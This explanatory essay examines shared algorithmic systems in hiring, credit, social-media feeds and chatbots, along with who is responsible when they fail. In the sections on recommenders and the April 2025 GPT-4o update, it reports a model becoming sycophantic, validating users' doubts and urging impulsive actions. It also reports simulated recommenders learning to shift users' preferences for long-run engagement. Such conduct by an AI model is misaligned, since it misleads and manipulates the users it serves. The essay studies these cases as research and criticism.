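An employer can switch off a hiring model more easily than a city can switch off its traffic signals, because no vehicles are moving when it stops. The fifth premise, that operators cannot easily stop the system, is therefore weak here. When a model makes a mistake, a qualified person doesn't get an interview or a loan, and usually neither that person nor the company finds out. The premises about shared faults and human supervision look stronger here than they do for most transport.

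### How a company gets a screening model

A screening model scores or sorts applicants before a recruiter looks at them. Employers often rent one as part of the software that collects their applications. Workday, an American company, offers a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the application and reports the match as strong, good, fair or low. Workday says customers can turn the feature on or off, according to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit against the company.

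*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vendor pymetrics built a separate model for each client. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. To train a model, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 current employees in the job as good examples and those of random people in its database as the contrast. The client influenced the model mainly by choosing the employees. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

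Lenders buy credit scores in much the same way. A lender sends an applicant's details to a credit bureau, gets a score back almost at once, and applies its own cut-off.

Such models usually run on the vendor's computers, so the vendor can retrain or replace one for every customer without customers installing anything. Suppose an update raises the share of applicants labelled "low" from 30% to 35%. An employer with 2,000 applicants a month would have 100 more applicants labelled "low" each month, but its recruiters would see the same labels as before and may conclude that this month's applicants are weaker. The third premise, about change after approval, therefore holds wherever the contract lets the vendor update the model without telling the customer.

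### Rejected everywhere

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use one model with the same settings, the chance is 30%.

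Each employer makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, and a qualified applicant gets three wrongful rejections on average. An employer that checked only its own error rate would notice no difference. Even if only a tenth of each employer's wrongful rejections come from a cause that all ten models share, about 3% of qualified applicants are rejected everywhere, roughly 5,000 times as many as with independent errors. This resembles a common-cause failure, except that the failures need not happen on the same day, because the trigger comes with the applicant.

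Bommasani and colleagues measured something close to this using pymetrics' records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If the decisions were independent at that rate, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four positions and 0.02% from all ten. This comparison is rough because some positions are more selective than others, but the researchers' more careful baseline was also well below the observed rates.

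Part of the cause is that applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, so one poor result counted in every application they made for most of a year. Also, 42 of the models served more than one company, though few people applied to two companies that shared a model.

The data don't show how many of these rejections were mistakes, because the researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were. Ten careful recruiters would also keep rejecting the same unsuitable person. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment in which 83,000 invented applications went to 108 large American companies, and rejections were about as independent as chance would predict. But those invented applicants were about equally appealing by design, so recruiters had little to agree on. The comparison probably makes the pymetrics results look more unusual than they are.

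The researchers had 495 of the models score 939 randomly chosen applicants, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But applicants needed to submit 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%. They would have needed only 10 if the models had been independent.

Buying from different vendors may not restore independence if the vendors build on similar language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated job markets in which firms all used one model, used different models from one company, or picked at random from many. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) summarises that work and reports that some applicants were rejected by every model even when the models differed. It adds that correlated biases in the models shut some groups out of every job more often than others.

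### How a more accurate model can worsen hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can leave some unlucky individuals worse off and also make hiring worse overall. In their model, two firms choose in random order, each hiring one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

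For example, suppose one of three candidates is excellent and the other two are ordinary. Each recruiter ranks the excellent one first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 65% of the time, second 20% and last 15%, so it is better than any recruiter. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
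|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 44% | 42.25% |
| The algorithm | 47.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance of hiring the excellent candidate, compared with 44% if both had kept their recruiters. If the shared ranking wrongly puts that candidate last, both firms miss them, whereas a second recruiter judging separately could still spot them. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which each driver's sensible choice makes everyone's trip longer.

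They prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm with this effect, but they don't prove that every shared algorithm has it. In the example, an algorithm that put the excellent candidate in the top two more than 88% of the time would beat the two recruiters.

Later work suggests that the loss is usually modest or avoidable. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a single algorithm could combine all the information in many separate ones, and so match or beat them. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve a great deal if firms consider their rivals when using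 the shared score, instead of simply following it. These are good replies to the claim that monoculture lowers the quality of hiring, but weaker ones to a person whom every employer has rejected, because a market can fill all its jobs with good candidates and still keep excluding another good candidate.

### What happens to the people a lender rejects

A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Suppose 10,000 people apply, the lender approves 6,000, and 300 of those default, while 3,200 of the 4,000 it rejects would have repaid. The lender's records show all 300 mistaken approvals but none of the 3,200 mistaken rejections. If it retrains its model on those records, it can correct the first kind of error but has no direct evidence of the second.

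If a model wrongly treats recent immigrants as bad risks, the lender makes them no loans, so next year's training data contain no recent immigrants who repaid, and the error can persist. Employers have the same problem because they never see how rejected applicants would have done the job. Pymetrics trained its models on current employees, so the data included no one who would have been good at the job but was never hired.

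To find out whether a rejection was a mistake, lenders sometimes check whether the person repaid a similar loan from another lender. This works only when lenders disagree. If they all use the same score and a similar cut-off, nobody lends to that person and there is no repayment record to check, so monoculture removes one of the better ways to find errors in the score.

A more reliable method is to approve a small random sample of the people the model would reject. If the lender approves 400 of its 4,000 rejected applicants and 80 default, the default rate in the group is about 20%, give or take 4 percentage points. At a loss of $5,000 per default, this costs $400,000, less the interest from those who repay. A sample of 40 would cost a tenth as much, but the margin of error would be 12 points. Defaulting may also harm the borrowers, not just the lender.

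### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A lender may misread the results even for the loans it makes, because its forecast affects whether borrowers repay. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues describe a bank that estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. They call a forecast performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts.

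Suppose 4% of a certain group of customers would default even at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted default raises the rate enough to add half a point of actual default. The bank retrains every year, so its new prediction is last year's actual default rate:

predicted default = 0.04 + 0.5 × previous prediction

If the bank first predicts a default rate of 4%, its later predictions rise to 6%, 7% and 7.5%. If it starts at 20%, they fall to 14%, 11% and 9.5%. Both sequences approach 8%. A prediction of 8% leads to a default rate of 8%, because 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.08. A regulator who compared the bank's forecasts with its records would find the forecasts accurate, even though half the defaults come from the interest rates the bank charged because of those forecasts.

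Retraining does not always settle. If each point of predicted default added 1.2 points of actual default, the predictions would run from 4% to 9%, 15% and 21%, and keep climbing until the bank stopped lending to the group. The general condition for settling is

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by a given amount, γ measures how sharply the model's error rises away from its best setting, and β measures how much the slope of that error changes when the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example, with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves every year. Perdomo and colleagues showed that if any of their assumptions fails, retraining may never settle.

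A stable model can still be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the stable point is arbitrarily far from the best one, and another in which retraining settles on a model that maximises the error it is supposed to reduce. A stable point is also much easier to find than the best one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that retraining a model once on the data it produced is enough to check that it is stable. Showing that it is the best model would require knowing what data every other model would have produced.

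The same survey notes that a bank might solve the interest-rate problem by predicting default separately for each rate it could charge. According to the survey, a harder problem is that customers change their behaviour to get a better score. Some performative effects are welcome. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate in order to help them, so they want the predictions to turn out wrong.

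### Recruiters who follow biased advice

Companies often answer such worries by saying that a person makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. Wilson and colleagues tested how much protection this review gives.

The researchers recruited people online in the United States and gave them four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Two qualified candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, with résumés that other people had rated as about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and served to identify participants who were not paying attention. Each participant made one choice without AI advice and three with it. The advice was neutral in one of the three, had a moderate racial bias that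 the researchers had measured in real language models in another, and recommended candidates of only one race in the third. After exclusions for inattention and for an error in some of the recommendations, 528 people and 1,526 choices remained.

The table shows the results for well-paid jobs. Participants had to pick three people, so most choices favoured one race or the other.

| AI advice | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant favoured white candidates |
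|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias toward white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias toward the other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias toward the other candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the advice was moderately biased, the participants' choices were almost as biased. Even people who rated the advice as poor chose differently when they had it. This looks like automation bias, but it was reasonable to use a recommendation to choose between four about equally good candidates, since the bias was visible only across many shortlists. A real recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time has the same difficulty noticing it.

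The participants were not professional recruiters and nobody's job depended on their choices, so the size of the effect may differ in a real company, though previous hiring experience made no clear difference in the study. The proposed remedy, taking a test of unconscious associations first, is less certain than the main result. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% when participants did this, but in the paper the drop is a trend, and none of the direct comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

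### The case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the best-known attempt to hold a vendor responsible for a shared model. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed, reasoning that the software, as he described it, took part in the decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. She wrote that Mobley had plausibly alleged a "unified policy" because these applicants all had to compete under the same recommendation system. More than 15,000 people have joined the claim.

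In June 2026 the judge in the Workday case let most of the claims under California law go ahead. The plaintiffs later asked to represent more groups of applicants, in claims based on race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday's tools apply common screening logic across employers, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris.

Workday replied on 10 November, in filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It says the three disputed features came from two companies, were trained on different data, and work as each customer configures them. It describes itself as a software vendor that made none of the decisions, and says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants report the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed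 feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

That last point is serious because a feature that was off can't have rejected anybody. But most applications end in rejection or silence however employers screen them. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared with the feature on and off, though Workday itself says the data obtained for the case don't include ages. No court has found that the software discriminates, and a hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

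### Rights after a rejection

The EU's Court of Justice has already rejected a similar argument about credit. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only general information and cited trade secrecy. EU data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person, but SCHUFA said it only supplied a number and the lender decided. In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the law would leave the applicant unprotected, because the lender could not explain the score and the bureau would not have to.

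Such scoring is now lawful in the EU only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent or a law with suitable safeguards. The ruling leaves open how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for these limits to apply. A bank whose staff glance at each score and almost always follow it may claim that the staff decide, but the hiring experiment gives reason to doubt this kind of review.

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify applicants of an adverse decision within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. If the lender used a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors. These notices work well when the data are wrong, such as when the report lists somebody else's debt. They help much less when the data are right but the model's prediction is wrong,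 because the reasons given to one applicant don't reveal a pattern across applicants. Job applicants have no general federal right to reasons. They get a notice mainly when an employer relies on a background report from an outside company.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for patterns of race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. But the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or heavily influence it, and each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found 18 published audits. Many of the other employers may not have used a covered tool, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, but outsiders can't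 tell which employers used one. In December 2025, auditors for the state comptroller reviewed 32 companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. The city's enforcement agency had found one problem among the same companies.

An audit can also miss bias by pooling data from too many positions. American regulators usually look for a group selected at less than four-fifths the rate of the most successful group. Across all pymetrics positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found that about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions had received 26% of Black applicants' applications. The city's guidance appears to let a vendor merge data from several employers, so an audit could report the passing ratio of 0.90.

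Connecticut employers have not been able to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. This gives them a reason to check the AI tools they buy, though they may depend on the vendor for the data they need to do so.

### Is one model easier to correct than thousands of recruiters?

Supporters of shared models reply that human recruiters discriminate too, and that nobody can audit them properly. A recruiter can't judge the same person again without remembering the first time, and may not know why one résumé seemed better than another. A model gives the same answer to the same data, which is how Bommasani and colleagues could score 939 people for hundreds of jobs those people had never applied for. If an audit finds a bias, the vendor can correct it for every customer at once, while training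 thousands of recruiters takes years and may change little. The hiring experiment partly supports this reply, since participants followed the advice whichever group it favoured, so a fair model might lead to fairer choices.

The reply is right about what an auditor could do with full access, but few auditors have it. The pymetrics study was possible because the company chose to share its data, and the researchers worry that their findings will discourage other companies from doing the same. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access, as the EU does for very large online platforms. Even with full access, an auditor can compare how often a model rejects different groups but cannot tell which rejected people would have done the job well unless some employers hire a few of them anyway.

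Employers could also do without the model more often than they suggest. Each pymetrics position drew about 2,400 applications, which Bommasani and colleagues consider too many for people to review. At one minute each, roughly what participants in the hiring experiment had per qualified résumé, one recruiter could review them all in a 40-hour working week. Many employers would find this expensive, but it is possible. Reading even a random tenth of the rejected applications would take under two hours per position and might reveal a faulty update before the next vacancy.

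## Systems that shape behaviour online

The software that chooses what people see online records within seconds whether they click, so it can correct its mistakes much faster than a hiring model can, because employers rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. But the software also keeps influencing the people it learns from, and after a while it may be hard to tell whether it has learned their preferences or changed them.

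### A control loop with people inside it

A recommender is a program that selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. It predicts how the user will respond to each item, ranks the items by those predictions, and records what the user does. Its owner repeatedly retrains it on these records. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying and staying on a post for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

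The order of posts depends on how much weight an engineer gives each kind of engagement. Suppose the system predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. For an insulting post about politics, the chances are 4% and 5%. If likes and replies count equally, the photo ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 to the insult's 0.09. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, the insult ranks higher, with 0.54 to the photo's 0.20.

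A recommender's feedback loop differs from a traffic signal's in two ways. SCOOT aims for 90% saturation and can stop adjusting when it gets there, but a recommender that maximises engagement has no target at which to stop. The recommender also measures and acts on people, whose interests may shift in response, much as a bank's forecast can change whether a customer repays.

### Predicting, influencing and manipulating

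A recommender predicts a preference when it correctly estimates what a user would want anyway, and influences one when it leads the user to want something they otherwise wouldn't have wanted. Manipulation has no agreed definition, but it usually means influence that bypasses a person's judgement and that the person would reject if they understood it.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a recommender is predicting what people want or influencing it. Suppose a man watches one video about baking bread, the feed shows him twenty more, and a month later he bakes every weekend. The recommender may have detected his interest early or created it, and his clicks would look the same either way. To tell the difference, we would need to know what he would have done without the recommender. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues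 (2022) approximate this by estimating how preferences would develop if users saw randomly chosen items. This is a rough substitute, since a random feed also influences people.

To see where influence might become manipulation, suppose a woman reads every report of a burglary in her town to the end, so her feed shows her one each evening. She becomes afraid and buys a better lock. Every report is true, and Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) rightly note in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that nobody should want to prevent people from changing their minds in response to good evidence. But if burglaries are falling, the selection of reports misleads her, and she might object if she knew why she kept seeing them.

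This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, so asking about intentions doesn't help much. It is easier to ask whether the recommender would score higher by changing the user.

### Why changing the user can pay

One argument is that a program rewarded for engagement over months can gain by making users easier to engage, even if it gets fewer clicks at first. Some people are easier to engage than others, for instance because they have one strong interest and there is plenty of material about it, and what people see can change their interests.

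Suppose a user with broad interests clicks on 3 of the 10 items a recommender shows her in each session, which makes 300 clicks in 100 sessions. If it shows mostly one topic instead, she clicks on only 2 items per session for the first 20 sessions, but her interest in the topic grows and she clicks on 6 per session for the remaining 80, which makes 520 clicks. A program rewarded for clicks over all 100 sessions would therefore show mostly that topic, while one rewarded only for the current session would not.

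The obvious way to stop a recommender from shaping its users' behaviour is to reward it only for the next click. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this works. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm itself causes. A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better, but also by making its users more predictable or driving away the unpredictable ones.

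In one of their tests, a program chooses at every step whether to cooperate or defect. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step. A program that counts only the immediate reward should always defect, and the simplest learning programs did. The researchers then ran many programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation then often spread, although each program still learned from immediate rewards alone. Programs that happened to cooperate tended to score better, so they were more likely to be copied.

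Platforms test several versions of an algorithm and keep the one that retains the most users. A company could therefore end up with a feed that changes people even though no engineer asked for one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service, where the same selection method made predictions more accurate and changed readers' interests faster and further. But they built the simulation so that showing an article always increased interest in its topic. The result shows that selection can exploit such an effect if it exists, but doesn't establish that real readers respond this way. A proposed remedy was to move each program between copies of its environment so that it didn't benefit from its own past influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

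Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences drift toward whatever the feed makes convenient. The table shows how well users' choices matched three sets of preferences: their preferences at the time, their original preferences, and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender trained for | Current preferences (engagement) | Original preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
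|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up with nothing that suited their original tastes. Training for immediate engagement also shifted users' tastes, though less. The penalty fixed most of this, but it reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, but a company competing for people's time might not accept it.

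These users were simulated too, and the researchers chose a setting where manipulation would be advantageous. They say that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice.

### What engagement ranking selects

Experiments with people have mostly studied political attitudes, which are only one of the things a feed might change. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order.

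The algorithm's posts expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average post from the algorithm would be angrier than about 68% of chronological posts. The algorithm's posts also expressed more hostility toward the other political side (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall but liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed, which suggests that the algorithm was not simply showing people the political posts they preferred.

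Ranking posts by what people said they wanted reduced anger, partisanship and hostility. But the drop in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from removing posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The study measured reactions to single posts within minutes, so it can't show whether anyone's views changed for longer.

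### Turning the algorithm off

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some consenting users a chronological feed for three months while others kept the usual algorithmic feed. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

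According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), users with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, or about a fifth less time than the algorithmic group. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts by 43% but increased posts from untrustworthy sources by 69%, from a low level. Political attitudes and affective polarisation (hostility toward the other party's supporters) did not measurably change.

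A second experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of its 23,377 participants. It found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. A third experiment removed reshared posts and found no effect on polarisation, though participants knew less about the news afterwards.

These are good reasons to doubt that a feed can easily change somebody's politics in three months, but they are weaker evidence about longer periods. Cunningham (2023) puts the effects on affective polarisation at less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a national rise of 1.1 over 40 years. Spread evenly, that rise is about 0.003 standard deviations every six weeks. An experiment that can only rule out effects larger than 0.03 would therefore miss an influence large enough to explain the whole trend,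 if its effects accumulated. They may not accumulate, and much of the rise came before social media existed.

The comparison is also weakened because Meta, which owns both platforms, temporarily changed the "usual" Facebook algorithm during part of the experiment. From around the start of November 2020, it introduced 63 temporary changes to Facebook's feed to make untrustworthy news less visible, according to University College Dublin's account of a critique whose senior author works there.

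### Turning it on

An algorithmic feed may already have affected someone who has used it for years, and switching it off doesn't undo those effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this on X, formerly Twitter, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some had previously used the chronological feed, so the researchers could also observe what happened when people switched to the algorithmic one.

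Among those people, switching the algorithm on made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. For people who already had the algorithm, switching it off changed none of these views. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

The likely explanation is that the algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some people followed those accounts and kept following them. After seven weeks with the algorithm, a person's chronological feed would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feed of someone who had never switched.

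The result needs some caution because only about 1,200 people started with the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may react differently from others. The study also covers only one platform in one summer. But it shows that a feed algorithm can keep shaping what people see after they have switched it off, which the usual idea of stopping a system doesn't account for. A stopped train, by contrast, has no further effect on the next junction.

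Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed one part of the feed instead of the whole algorithm. In summer 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days of normal use, the extension changed their feeds for a week, moving such posts down for some people and adding more of them for others.

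People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each effect to about three years of the national trend. The estimates are imprecise (the first effect could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees), and nobody checked whether the effects lasted.

Reposts and likes did not measurably change, and hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones. These results fit poorly with the simplest version of the incentive argument, in which platforms profit from hostility. They also suggest that a platform could reduce hostility without losing much engagement.

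Together, these experiments show that ranking can change what people feel, whom they follow and sometimes what they think. None of them shows a real recommender learning to change its users in order to earn more from them later, and that part of the argument still depends on simulations.

### Persuasion by chatbot

Chatbots could influence people more directly, because they can answer objections. Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven leading models from four companies in two survey experiments with 19,145 people (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, whereas earlier research had found no advantage over ordinary campaign methods. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least, so a chatbot's influence depends partly on which company's model it uses.

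Researchers set the conditions of a survey experiment, so the result doesn't show how often chatbots change people's minds in ordinary use. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may never discuss politics with it.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and unintentionally made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

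OpenAI trains such a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

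Giving user approval more weight in training can lead a model to flatter users. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user approval for the rest, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If each counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5, and training will then favour flattery.

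OpenAI's checks missed the problem for different reasons:

- The automated tests of behaviour looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they had not been asked to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about its tone.

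OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A larger A/B test would not have helped, because people often enjoy flattery, and a bigger sample would only have measured their approval more precisely. Similarly, a staged rollout can stop a bad update only if the maker is measuring what is wrong with it.

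The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. This reduced much of the problem without retraining. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. A manager retraining staff could not change how that many people are treated in two days, or undo the change in one. Waymo, by comparison, took eight weeks to repair its school-bus fault across a few thousand cars. The ChatGPT incident therefore supports the premises about shared faults and about change after approval. It counts against the premise about stopping, because OpenAI owned the model, still had the old version, and could replace it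 everywhere.

Rolling back the software could not undo what people had already done on its advice. A model can also become harder to replace once users are attached to it. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many people complained that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

### What outsiders can observe

Users noticed the flattery because they could read it. A change in ranking is harder to detect because each person sees only their own feed and doesn't know what was left out.

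Independent researchers partly get around this with browser extensions, as in the three studies of Twitter and X. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* stresses that Piccardi's team did not need the platform's cooperation. But an extension covers only volunteers, usually on desktop computers, and Piccardi and colleagues did not have access to all the posts X was choosing from. Gauthier and colleagues add that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing. Published code helps only a little, because the ranking also depends on the trained model and each user's history.

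Researchers who work with the platform they study get better data but have less independence. In the 2020 US election studies, Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not censor the findings. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

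The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to some data. Qualifying researchers can ask for public data, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025, researchers can also apply for internal data to study systemic risks in the EU, and this data may include the results of a platform's own A/B tests.

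A national regulator decides on each application for internal data. It checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the work and can protect the data. The platform may ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers don't always receive data they have a right to. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

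Sample size matters because outsiders are most likely to miss small effects. To reliably detect a one-percentage-point shift in a yes-or-no opinion with a simple comparison, researchers need about 39,000 people in each of two groups, though fewer if they question the same people before and after. The three browser-extension studies had between 806 and 4,965 participants. A platform with 45 million users could run the test on less than 0.2% of them.

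## Who is responsible, and whether they are able to act

In transport, whoever has a duty to act does not always have the means to do so. Social media has a similar split, where a platform with 45 million users can find out how its feed affects them, but the regulator that answers to the public has to request the data. It helps to separate three kinds of responsibility. Operational responsibility is the duty to keep a system safe while it runs. Accountability is the duty to explain afterwards what happened and why. Legal liability determines who pays compensation or faces punishment.

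At the junction with the burst water main, the engineer on shift is responsible for operating the signal. The head of the city's transport department has to explain the delayed ambulance to the council. A court would decide whether the city, the app's owner or the car's operator owes the patient anything. An insurer might pay the patient in full without anyone explaining why the car stood still.

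### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. On his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it. The maker or user of an ordinary machine usually meets both conditions. But if a machine keeps learning in use, its behaviour depends partly on experience its maker never saw, and its operator can't predict from the program what the machine will do next. Blaming either would then be unfair. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, and thought society had to accept it or give up such machines.

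Critics reply that responsibility rarely requires foreseeing the particular event. A dog's owner doesn't know whom it will bite, and a company with thousands of driverless cars doesn't know which car will make an error at which junction, but both know the kind of risk they are taking. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, because people have many ways of holding one another responsible and can adapt them to new technology. The law can also impose strict liability, which makes somebody pay without proof of fault. That compensates the victim but doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame, which was Matthias's question.

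The road incidents mostly support Matthias's critics. Nobody doubted which company had to repair the school-bus fault, even though its engineers had not foreseen it. Matthias's argument is more plausible where learned systems with different owners affect one another, because each owner can truthfully say that nobody told them to expect the other system's behaviour.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person, usually the one nearest the machine, such as a pilot or a control-room operator, who may have had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". They absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

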